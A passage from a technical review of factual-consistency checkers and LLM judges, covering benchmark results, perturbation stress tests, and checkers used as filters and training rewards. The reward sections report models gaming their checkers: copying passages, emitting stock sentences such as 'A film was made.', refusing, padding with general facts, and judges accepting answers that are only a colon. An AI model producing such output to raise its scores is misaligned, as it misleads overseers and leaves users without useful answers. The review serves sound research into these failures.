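They recommend judging each document separately and taking the highest score, which makes order irrelevant. For GPT-4o, this was almost as accurate as reading everything together (63.3 versus 64.1 percent), but when there are many documents, judging them separately brings back the problem of the best chunk. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, compromises by selecting the chunks most relevant to a claim and giving them to the checker together, in their original order. This cut token use by more than 80 percent without lowering accuracy.

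The compromise depends on finding the right chunks, and similarity to the claim doesn't reliably identify them. Schuster and colleagues point out that a sentence saying the document will later discuss whether a claim is true closely resembles the claim but provides no evidence for it. In the contracts they studied, when each method had to find 80 percent of the relevant passages, 31 percent of the passages returned by the best similarity search were relevant, compared with 41 percent for a search using NLI scores.

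## Language models as checkers: which perturbations still work

Most of the checkers that failed the tests so far are small models trained for the job. Many developers now use an LLM judge instead, which can score a text in two ways:

- **Direct rating.** The prompt contains the source, the generated text and an instruction, such as to rate consistency from 0 to 100. The model reads everything together and writes a score, sometimes after an explanation.
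- **Claim splitting.** The model checks short claims one at a time, as in FActScore, and the score is the share that the source supports.

For the library summary with the wrong cost, claim splitting gives a score of 50 percent because one of the two claims is false. Direct rating has no such formula, so the judge might output 50, or 20 because the cost is the main fact, or 90 because the rest is correct.

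A direct judge has some advantages against surface edits. Its training text is far more varied than MNLI's sentence pairs, so it is less likely to rely on word overlap or "not" as cues. It also gives one score for the whole text, so a copied sentence can't raise an average of sentence scores. But the model may not compare every detail with the source. It can miss a wrong digit, which is one token among hundreds, and it can rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source.

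The best evidence for this resistance comes from Ramprasad and Wallace. Their judge ChatGPT-DA, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, separated corrections from harmless rewrites better than their other five checkers, and filler phrases barely changed its score. Larger and newer models probably resist the same fillers at least as well. But Ramprasad and Wallace didn't search for a phrase that works specifically on GPT-4o-mini, so one may exist.

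### Errors that judges miss

A judge that resists filler must also catch plain mistakes. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then inserted errors of 22 types into the answers, from misspellings and wrong units to ignored instructions. Graduate students checked the altered answers. Of the 2,400 in the benchmark, 1,884 have a real flaw and 516 are harmless rewrites.

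The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade answers. On average, they missed more than half of the drops in quality. This says little about consistency checking, because in most of the tests the judge had only the question and had to rely on its own knowledge. In one setup it also received the original answer as a gold answer, and GPT-4-Turbo then did much better on factual errors:

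| Edit | Missed without a gold answer | Full marks with a gold answer | 9 or 10 out of 10 with a gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name replaced | 51% | 9% | 28% |
| Number changed | 59% | 8% | 36% |
| Fact negated | 46% | 0% | 12% |
| Term replaced by a related one | 51% | 1% | 30% |
| Wrong fact added | 56% | 3% | 25% |
| Fact removed | 64% | 52% | 78% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues counted an error as missed if the altered answer scored no lower than the original or, in the tests with a gold answer, if it got full marks. GPT-4-Turbo missed 11 percent of the factual errors when it had the gold answer. Most of these misses involved removing a fact, which doesn't make a text inconsistent. Excluding removed facts, it missed 4 percent of the errors (17 of 414).

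The last column is less reassuring because 26 percent of the altered answers, again excluding those with facts removed, scored 9 or 10 out of 10. A score of 9 would be high enough to pass under most pass marks. GPT-4-Turbo usually detected a problem but often deducted only one point.

The harmless rewrites show how much of each judge's success came from strictness. All four judges in the next table had the gold answer:

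| Judge | Factual errors given full marks | Harmless rewrites given full marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 11% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 13% |
| Prometheus 2 | 62% | 38% |

Llama 3 70B missed almost no errors because it almost never gave full marks. GPT-4-Turbo had the best balance, but it marked down more than a third of the harmless rewrites. It also struggled with chronology errors, as the judges on MontageLie did with reordered events. Even with the gold answer in the prompt, it gave full marks to 47 of the 71 answers with such an error.

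Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, confirmed on newer data that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether its prompt includes the source. They ran three judges on LLM-AggreFact, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy was between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source, not far above guessing, and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. Paying for a stronger model therefore doesn't make up for leaving out the source.

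In another of their tests, placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points. Irrelevant text seems to do much less damage here than it did to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the test with the llama article.

### Direct rating against claim splitting

Gharsallah and colleagues compared direct rating and claim splitting on their graded answers, which range from A0, the faithful paraphrase, to A4, in which most of the facts are wrong. Each level adds errors to the one before. They published the paper in September 2026 but ran the experiments in 2025, using 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset.

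Six open models rated the answers directly. The main claim-splitting method was RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, running on GPT-4o-mini. It splits both the answer and the gold answer into claims and checks them in both directions. If P is the share of the answer's claims that the gold answer supports, and R is the share of the gold answer's claims that the answer covers, then

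score = 2PR/(P + R)

Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper version in which an open model splits the text and a DeBERTa-based NLI model gives the verdicts. The table shows the Pearson and Kendall correlations between error level and score. Pearson's is −1 if the score falls by the same amount at each level, while Kendall's is −1 as long as the score falls at each level.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
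|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Direct rating | Phi-4, 14 billion | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct rating | Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Direct rating | Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Direct rating | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Direct rating | Prometheus 2, 7 billion | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Claim splitting (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
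| Claim splitting with NLI | Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim splitting with NLI | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Claim splitting tracked error severity better than every direct judge. The two rows for Llama 3.3 give the fairest comparison because they use the same model, which did better when it only split the text and a much smaller NLI model produced the verdicts.

The design of the test favours claim splitting, though. The levels differ in how many facts are wrong, and claim splitting counts facts. A checker that applies the strict definition of consistency would do badly, since one error is enough to make an answer inconsistent. It would give A0 a score of 1 and the other four levels 0. Its Pearson correlation with the levels 0 to 4 would be

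−2/√(10 · 0.8) ≈ −0.71

which is about what the direct judges got, although every verdict would be right. Their Kendall correlations are stronger than this strict checker's (about −0.63, adjusted for ties), so they did distinguish degrees of error to some extent. The results support claim splitting for measuring how bad a text is, but they don't show that it is better at deciding whether a text contains an error at all.

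Using a short gold answer instead of a source also limits the result, because a judge can perform very differently with one than with the other. Kumar and colleagues found that on news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 55.2 percent, slightly below the 56.5 percent it reached with nothing to compare against. Good summaries of the same article often include different details, so a mismatch with one of them doesn't indicate an error.

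Neither claim splitting nor direct judging wins consistently in other comparisons. Claim splitting barely helped GPT-4 in the MiniCheck team's test, and on MontageLie's reordered events GPT-4o-mini did better as a direct judge. Kumar and colleagues built a checker that links each claim to its evidence with a small entailment model. On text that stays close to its source, it found 92.7 percent of the errors, compared with 91.5 percent for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy was only 52.2 percent. Claim splitting also brings back averaging and its weakness to padding, so a developer who switches to it for finer scores loses one of the main advantages of an LLM judge.

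### Current models and single changed facts

The judges in most of these tests are two or more years old. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a harder kind of error. For each question, they had a language model change one fact wherever it occurred in the supporting passages. In one case, a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35 percent rise. Each model then answered the questions from the altered passages and judged all three models' answers against the original passages, with no hint that anything had changed.

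This method produces more natural errors than editing a finished answer. The false value fits the rest of the text because the model wrote the text as if the value were true. Most of the changes were to names, numbers, dates and causes, and a few were reversed relations and negations.

When an answer adopted the false value, the judges flagged it 84.6 percent of the time. They caught 78 to 91 percent of errors across the nine pairings of judge and answer writer, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best judge for all three writers. The judges were no more lenient towards answers from their own model. When they flagged an error, they nearly always pointed to a passage that contained the changed fact, so few of the catches were lucky guesses.

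Some of the apparent misses are labelling mistakes. GPT-5.4 labelled which answers adopted the false value, and when a person reviewed nine apparent misses, only six were real. At that rate, the judges would have missed about 10 percent of the errors instead of 15, but nine cases are too few to rely on. The same reviewer found no real false alarms among 25 apparent ones. In 22 of them, the judge had correctly flagged a different error that the altered passages had not caused.

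Answers that gave both the true and the false value were harder for the judges to catch. They flagged only 67 percent of these, perhaps because the true value matched the source and made the answer look well supported, though the sample was only 45 answers. The padded library summary that gives the cost as both $12 million and $21 million is a similar case, so self-contradiction may still fool current judges.

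*C2-Faith* (2026) found a similar pattern in step-by-step reasoning, where the judge checks whether each step follows from the ones before. It inserted errors into reasoning chains and tested three judges, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Few errors fooled all three, and those that did were mostly plausible changes of wording with no clear clash between symbols. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate but also flagged 29.6 percent of the unaltered chains.

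These results suggest that crude edits no longer work well on the best judges, but that these judges still miss a plausible wrong fact in a fluent answer roughly once in seven to ten attempts. Selvam and Ghosh didn't break the rate down by type of edit, so their results don't show whether wrong numbers are still harder to catch than wrong names. They also didn't test filler, paraphrase or padding, so the GPT-4o-mini results remain the main evidence on those.

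Their test also doesn't establish whether a judge uses the source. The original passages were generally true, so an answer that contradicted them was usually false in the world as well. A judge that already knew the attendance figure could have caught the error without reading the passage. A test of whether judges use the source needs passages that contradict common knowledge.

### Sources that contradict common knowledge

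Ramprasad and Wallace ran such a test on GPT-4o-mini with ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, it has an altered version and a document rewritten so that the altered version appears to be true. This gives four combinations:

| Source | Summary with the real fact | Summary with the altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Supported | Unsupported |
| Altered | Unsupported, though true | Supported, though false |

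A judge that relies only on the source should distinguish supported from unsupported summaries equally well in both rows. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2 percent of cases with ordinary sources and in 3.1 percent with altered sources, where the unsupported summary was true. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, and the change was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

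The fifteenfold increase amounts to about 29 extra wrong rankings per thousand, and in nearly 97 percent of cases the judge did not prefer the unsupported summary. For news or company documents, which rarely contradict well-known facts, the effect on overall accuracy would be negligible. Some of the increase may also come from flaws in the rewritten documents, because one that still contained a trace of the real fact would give the true summary some support.

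The 3 percent could also understate the problem, because it counts only complete reversals. If the judge gives the supported summary 90 and the unsupported one 85, the ranking is right, but both would pass a threshold of 80. The gap between scores did narrow, but a p-value doesn't measure by how much.

The errors are also likely to occur where they do the most harm. A summarizer with the same general knowledge as the judge may "correct" a source that seems wrong. In an example from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), the input data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. A consistency checker should reject that sentence, but a judge's general knowledge could lead it to accept it. Such cases could be common when sources contain fiction, updated facts or disputed claims.

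Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects when they replaced a short reference answer instead of a whole document. Thirteen judges had to decide whether an answer matched the reference. Each question came with one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, so the right verdict always depended on the reference alone. The replacement was either a plausible wrong answer or a random one of the same type, such as another person's name. These are some accuracies, in percent, for random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions:

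| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, without reasoning | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

A judge that ignored the replaced reference and relied on the true answer would score 0, and one that rejected every answer would score 50. GPT-4o's result is close to the second score, and Lee and colleagues report that judges mostly failed by rejecting the answer that matched the replaced reference. When the researchers instead chose a replacement that agreed with the judge's own answer, accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore do the task, and the conflict between the replaced reference and their own knowledge caused the errors.

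SciQ was the worst case. GPT-4o fell by 22 points with plausible replacements and by 49 with random ones. A whole document that explains the altered fact is probably easier to follow than a bare, absurd reference answer, which would help explain why Ramprasad and Wallace found such a small effect. They also measured rankings, while Lee and colleagues counted every wrong verdict.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and allowing Qwen3 to reason removed most of its drop. Larger models without reasoning were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the bias might grow with stronger models, citing GPT-5.2. But its evidence seems to come from questions that the model should answer from memory, where a conflicting passage led it to answer incorrectly. Following the text too readily is nearly the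 opposite fault, and GPT-5's results under a direct test are stronger evidence.

In the most recent study, Kochelka and colleagues had nine open models turn small sets of data into sentences. Some of the data were true, some were about invented entities, and some contradicted the facts. LLM judges and human annotators then rated how faithful the sentences were, from 1 to 5. On 108 held-out sentences, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gave the same score as the annotators about 70 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did so 48 percent of the time.

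Kimi K3 gave higher scores than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points when the data were true, 0.25 when they were invented and 0.16 when they were false. The 0.19-point difference between true and false data is about 5 percent of the scale, which is too little to change most verdicts but matters more in research that looks for small effects. On the same sentences, the models' loss of faithfulness on false data was 0.05 points with Kimi K3 as the judge and 0.18 with DeepSeek, so most of the loss that DeepSeek measured came from the choice of judge. Kochelka and colleagues didn't report whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has the same bias.

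### True additions that the source doesn't mention

A claim can also be true when the source neither states nor contradicts it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that current judges treat such claims very differently. They had people label 900 answers from three small open models as factually correct or not. Seven judges then compared the answers with short reference answers, once with a prompt about faithfulness to the reference and once with one about factual correctness.

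About 499 of the answers were correct, but many contained true details that were missing from the reference. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the correct answers (76 percent) and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 (17 percent). Under the other prompt, the two models gave similar results. Valjakka and colleagues count these flags as errors because they wanted to label whether the answers were true. Judged as consistency checks, most of GPT-5.4's flags were probably right, and Claude Opus 4.7 probably accepted unsupported details because they were true.

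Both models are strong, so the difference seems to come from how they interpret the task rather than how well they read. A developer who swaps judges but keeps the prompt may therefore change the standard of consistency without noticing. A test made only of wrong names, numbers and negations would not reveal the change, because these count as errors under both standards.

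## What the failures mean for checkers used as rewards and filters

Developers use checkers to measure errors, but also to choose which texts go into a training set, which of several drafts a user sees, and which outputs a model learns to produce more often. The errors a checker misses matter more in these uses because high-scoring texts are the ones selected or reinforced, including unfaithful texts the checker can't recognize.

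Stress tests don't measure this risk, because selection and training favour whichever errors get high scores, however rare those errors were at first.

### Filtering out unfaithful texts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated texts, of which 200 are unfaithful, and a checker that passes 90 percent of the faithful texts and 30 percent of the unfaithful ones. Filtering leaves 720 faithful and 60 unfaithful texts, which reduces the unfaithful share from 20 percent to 7.7 percent.

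If the errors shift to a kind that the checker passes 80 percent of the time, the filtered set has 160 unfaithful texts among 880, or 18.2 percent. The filter then barely lowers the error rate, but it still discards 80 faithful texts.

Errors can shift in this way if a developer filters repeatedly. Suppose only 20 of the original 200 errors are of the hard kind. The checker passes 16 of those and 44 of the other 180, which gives the same 60 as before. The developer trains a new model on the texts that passed, and the new model makes each kind of error as often as its training data did. Repeating this gives:

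| Model | Easy errors per 1,000 texts | Hard errors per 1,000 texts | Share of all errors that the checker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 20 | 30% |
| After one round | 56 | 21 | 39% |
| After two rounds | 16 | 19 | 55% |

In this example, the filter cuts errors from 200 to about 35, but it removes few of the hard ones. A developer who still trusts the original 30 percent will underestimate how many of the remaining errors get through.

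*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an NLI model to filter XSum's training summaries, and 60 percent passed. When people rated 100 of XSum's reference summaries under a strict rule, they judged about 24 percent fully supported. If the training summaries are similar, at most 40 percent of those that passed were fully supported. Training a summarizer on the filtered data instead of all the data raised the share of its summaries that the NLI model accepted from 64 to 75 percent. The share that people judged fully supported rose from 27 to 31 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

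### Choosing the best of several texts

A filter treats all texts above its pass mark alike. Best-of-n selection puts more pressure on the checker, because a developer generates n texts for the same source and keeps only the one with the highest score. Suppose one text in a hundred contains an error that gets a near-perfect score, and such a text is always selected if there is one. The chance of selecting one is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4 percent for n = 4, 15 percent for n = 16 and 47 percent for n = 64. These are upper limits, because a faithful text may score just as high. As n grows, errors that the checker can detect become less likely to be selected, so selection can help with a few candidates and do harm with many.

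Using a checker to pick from a few candidate summaries seems to help. Maynez and colleagues used an entailment model to choose among four systems' summaries of each article, and the share of faithful summaries rose by almost 5 percentage points.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) chose among up to 2,048 summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality fell off much sooner when the summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by models trained on human preferences. ROUGE isn't a consistency checker, but the same test would work for one. The study also found that people rated best-of-n texts and texts from reinforcement learning about equally good if their average reward was the same. Best-of-n selection could therefore preview the effects of training against a checker without running the training.

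*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied answers written from retrieved passages, with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck as the checker. Picking the best of eight answers increased the amount of text copied from the passages for all four models and all four datasets. Later training increased copying much more.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, warn that selecting summaries with a single checker can overfit to that checker. They chose among 16 summaries using both a consistency score and agreement with 64 other summaries from the same model, reasoning that an invented detail is unlikely to recur in many of them. On one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, selecting with the checker FENICE alone raised the average FIZZ score from 39.4 to 55.8. The gain therefore carried over to a second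 checker, though one that works in a similar way. Adding the agreement score reduced the FIZZ score to 52.4 but raised the MENLI entailment score from 6.0 to 10.4. The MENLI gain is weak evidence because MENLI was also used to measure agreement. People preferred the combined method's summaries, which is better evidence that it helps.

### Entailment as a training reward

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure repeatedly. The model writes several texts, the checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of updates, the model may mostly write text that it rarely wrote at first. To limit this drift, most developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

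The standard formula for checkers scores each sentence by its best match in the evidence, then averages the scores. It is still used as a reward. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses a version of it, with a heavy penalty for contradictions, to guide a search for faithful answers. But only the best-scoring snippet counts for each sentence. If one snippet contradicts the sentence and an irrelevant one is neutral, the formula uses the neutral score and the penalty has no effect.

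Training against a checker can reduce errors, lead to text that is safe but empty, or produce unfaithful text that the checker accepts. All three occurred to some degree in Roit and colleagues' study. They started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 summarizer and rewarded it according to the probability an NLI model assigned to the article entailing the summary. Three people then rated each summary for a set of 100 articles, answering "no" if it deviated even slightly from the source.

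| Summarizer | Fully supported, according to people | Accepted by the reward checker | Average length in tokens | Summary words that occur in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.3% | 63.9% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Stronger drift penalty | 39.0% | 83.2% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Weaker drift penalty | 56.6% | 94.7% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The weaker penalty really did improve the summaries. People were twice as likely to find a summary fully supported, and more often said it covered the important points (78 versus 62 percent). The model used more of the article's words but didn't copy long passages.

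Together, the two columns of verdicts suggest that training removed most of the errors the checker could detect and left about as many undetected ones as before, as in the filtering example. Out of 100 summaries by the original model, the checker accepts 64 but only 27 are fully supported, so it accepts at least 37 unfaithful ones. After training with the weaker penalty, it accepts 95 and 57 are fully supported, so it accepts at least 38 unfaithful ones.

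Roit and colleagues inspected the errors that remained in 100 of the best model's summaries, 39 of which were unfaithful by majority vote. In 28 of those, the model had added a small detail such as a name, a number or a job title, and the reward checker had accepted most of these. One summary called a man an ambassador although the article didn't give his job. The researchers suggest that the checker relied on its own knowledge in such cases.

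Some of the gain also came from leaving things out. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training with the stronger penalty, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as why the police had arrested someone. In 13 it had become less specific, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". A summary that drops an unsupported detail is more faithful, and readers evidently didn't mind the shorter summaries. But under the same settings, a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, cut too much and wrote summaries half as long as the references.

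### Safe but empty answers

Pham and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that MiniCheck accepts. The table shows how training changed the answers of Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. A word counts as copied if it is part of a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

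| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Checker reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With drift and copying penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose in all three training runs while the answers became less useful. Without penalties, the model mostly copied a short piece of text. Adding a drift penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled the refusals. With a copying penalty as well, the model refused to answer most questions.

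Copying raises the reward because copied sentences are safer. MiniCheck rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences that the untrained model had written itself and 4.2 percent of those it had copied. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences is copied, the expected reward is

0.847 + ρ · (0.958 − 0.847)

Answers with no copied sentences score about 85 percent on average, and answers made up only of copied sentences score about 96. Copied sentences do tend to be more accurate. In a separate set of answers labelled by people, 1.9 percent of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2 percent of written ones. Even a perfect checker would therefore reward copying. But copying alone yields only about 96 percent on average, so the model must also have gained by leaving out risky sentences to reach a reward of 98.9.

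Llama-3.1-8B learned an even simpler solution when trained without a drift penalty. It answered questions with a few stock sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, while the share of expected answers fell from 35.2 to 0.5 percent.

Pham and colleagues got much better results by changing what the reward counts. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and the question alone doesn't support it. They also score each sentence separately. The usual method gives every sentence the reward of the whole answer, so it reinforces copied and empty sentences whenever the rest of the answer does well. With the new reward, four models wrote more supported sentences of their own on all five test sets, and an independent language model found a lower share of errors in them. Human reviewers also found fewer errors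 in the one case they checked, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent.

A drawback of the new reward is that models trained with it also answered questions that the passages couldn't answer. The original models had often rightly refused these questions, and a language-model judge preferred the refusals.

Two studies from 2025 found related problems with rewards that measure the share of claims supported by web pages. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report that such a reward can make answers shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact earns the same score as fifty. They also describe answers that avoid the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model said that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

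To see what each reward contributes, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of rewards for precision (the share of claims that are supported), detail (the number of supported claims) and relevance. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, so 50 percent in the last column means equal quality.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred the trained model |
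|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

In this comparison, the precision reward didn't reduce detail. The answers had more supported claims and less than half as many unsupported ones, but some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail reward raised precision by another 5 points, but the number of unsupported claims didn't fall. The extra precision came from general true statements, which the model had learned to add as padding without being told to. Adding the relevance reward instead kept nearly all the gain in precision and made the answers slightly better than the original ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't have people check these results, but they used different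 models for training and evaluation.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with an all-or-nothing reward. An answer gets 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise, so padding doesn't raise the reward. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, compared with 40.6 percent under an averaged reward. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, hardly changed (54.7 to 53.9), while the averaged reward lowered it to 42.2. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

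The all-or-nothing rule doesn't prevent empty answers, though. "I don't know" gets full marks because it contradicts nothing, and when the drift penalty was too weak, the model's answers became too short to be useful. The rule would also need to change for factual consistency, because it gives full marks to an invented detail that no page contradicts.

### Unfaithful text that passes

Researchers have seen training produce both real improvement and empty text, but they have less evidence that it produces unfaithful text that a checker accepts. Roit and colleagues did observe such text, in summaries with unsupported names and job titles, but judging by their numbers, training seems to have left these errors in place rather than made them more common.

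The stress tests suggest that training could produce worse failures. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of faulty summaries by appending filler, and a model could in principle learn to do the same. It could also learn to put true events in a false order, since a reward that averages over separate claims wouldn't penalize that. These are inferences, as none of the training studies described here reports a model that learned to do either. The padded answers under the precision and detail rewards come closest, but they still contained fewer unsupported claims than the original model's answers.

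A model may not learn such tricks if an empty answer earns the same reward more easily. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, provide some evidence for this. They rewarded a generator for writing unfaithful answers that a detector missed in some of its ten attempts. With only this reward, the generator tended to write faithful answers, which the detector was right not to flag. When the researchers withheld the reward from faithful answers, the generator turned to trivial answers and refusals, and they had to penalize those too. Training the detector on the remaining answers improved it, so at least some of them were probably real errors that it had been missing.

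Much cruder inputs can fool LLM judges used as rewards. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges comparing answers with a reference solution often accepted answers consisting only of a colon or the words "Thought process:". They first noticed the problem when a model in training began to write almost nothing but such answers.

### When a checker makes a useful reward

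A reward based on a checker that misses some errors can still help a lot if the model makes many errors that the checker detects. XSum left much room for improvement, since people found only 27 percent of the original summaries fully supported. There is less room when the model is already good. On summaries of Reddit posts, the reward checker accepted 94 percent even before training. Training raised the score from Q², a question-answering checker not used in the reward, by only 3 points, compared with 14 on XSum. Pham and colleagues' models also started with high rewards, which may be one reason why shortcuts made up so much of what they learned.

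A limit on drift helps, but it doesn't prevent every shortcut. In theory, training with a drift penalty of weight β leads to a model that writes a text y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y and R(y) is the reward. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its relative probability grows by a factor of exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12. A strange phrase that the original model writes once in a million answers would still be very rare after such a change, but a refusal that it gives 6 percent of the time could become common. Real training usually stops well before this point, but the formula fits the results. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B no longer fell back on its stock sentences, but Qwen3.5-9B refused more often. The penalty would probably also do little against a filler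 like "The document discusses", because language models often write that anyway.

A stronger penalty isn't always better. Roit and colleagues' summarizer with the weaker penalty was the most faithful, and people found its summaries the most concise. Finding the right strength takes testing, and the reward can't serve as the test because it nearly always rises.

Evaluation by a different checker is more informative. On XSum, the Q² score rose from 41.1 to 54.8, which is evidence that the improvement was real. But a second checker can share the first one's weaknesses. A smaller version of MiniCheck, not used in the training, accepted 99.8 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's stock sentences that weren't copied. Other measures exposed the problem. The average answer shrank from 24 words to 8, and almost none of the expected answers appeared. The second checker should therefore work differently from the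 first, and the evaluation should also measure whether the answers are useful.

A reward for usefulness can't replace the consistency reward, however. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded only general quality, as rated by a language model, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent.

Human ratings remain the best test of whether training worked. The checker used as the reward for Roit and colleagues' best summarizer accepted 95 percent of its summaries, but people still found fault with more than 40 percent of them. A few hundred ratings were enough to reveal this, and collecting them costs little compared with training an 11-billion-parameter model.

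## Making checkers harder to fool

Methods such as CORE and DoveScore change how a checker combines its verdicts, so they can't help when the verdict on a single claim is wrong. Developers have mostly tried to improve individual verdicts by training checkers on perturbed examples or combining checkers of different types. Both can raise scores on stress tests, but a checker trained on perturbed examples may still recognize only the kinds of edits it saw in training, as the original FactCC did.

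### Retraining FactCC on perturbed claims

Chen and colleagues also used AdvFact's rules to make training data. They halved FactCC's original training set and added 34,912 examples made with the same four types of edit as the tests. They trained another version on the halved set alone to separate the effect of the new examples from the effect of the halving. The table gives accuracy in percent. Every column except the last uses the 503 claims from FactCC's own test and their edited versions.

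| Training data | Original claims | Antonyms | Numbers | Names | Details deleted | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the original FactCC) | 86.1 | 13.0 | 55.2 | 86.6 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| Half | 88.3 | 9.0 | 52.2 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 65.4 |
| Half, plus perturbed examples | 88.1 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 69.9 |

The perturbed examples raised accuracy by 71 points on antonyms and 35 on numbers. These gains are slightly larger than the gains over the original FactCC, because the halving had lowered accuracy on both.

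The original FactCC still did better than the retrained version on the heavily reworded XSum summaries. The halving caused this loss by lowering accuracy 11.9 points, of which the perturbed examples recovered 4.4. Accuracy exaggerates the loss, because about 92 percent of these summaries are unfaithful and a checker can score higher just by rejecting more. On 118 faithful XSum claims with details deleted, the original FactCC accepted 39 percent, the halved version 51 percent and the retrained one 46 percent. If they accept other faithful XSum summaries at the same rates, their balanced accuracies would be about 60, 59 and 59 percent.

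Chen and colleagues also tried adding human-written reference summaries to the training data, so that FactCC would see more paraphrase. The next table shows the share of reference summaries that each version accepted, before and after the antonym rule made them false:

| Training data | Faithful summaries accepted | Falsified summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original FactCC) | 40.6% | 36.8% |
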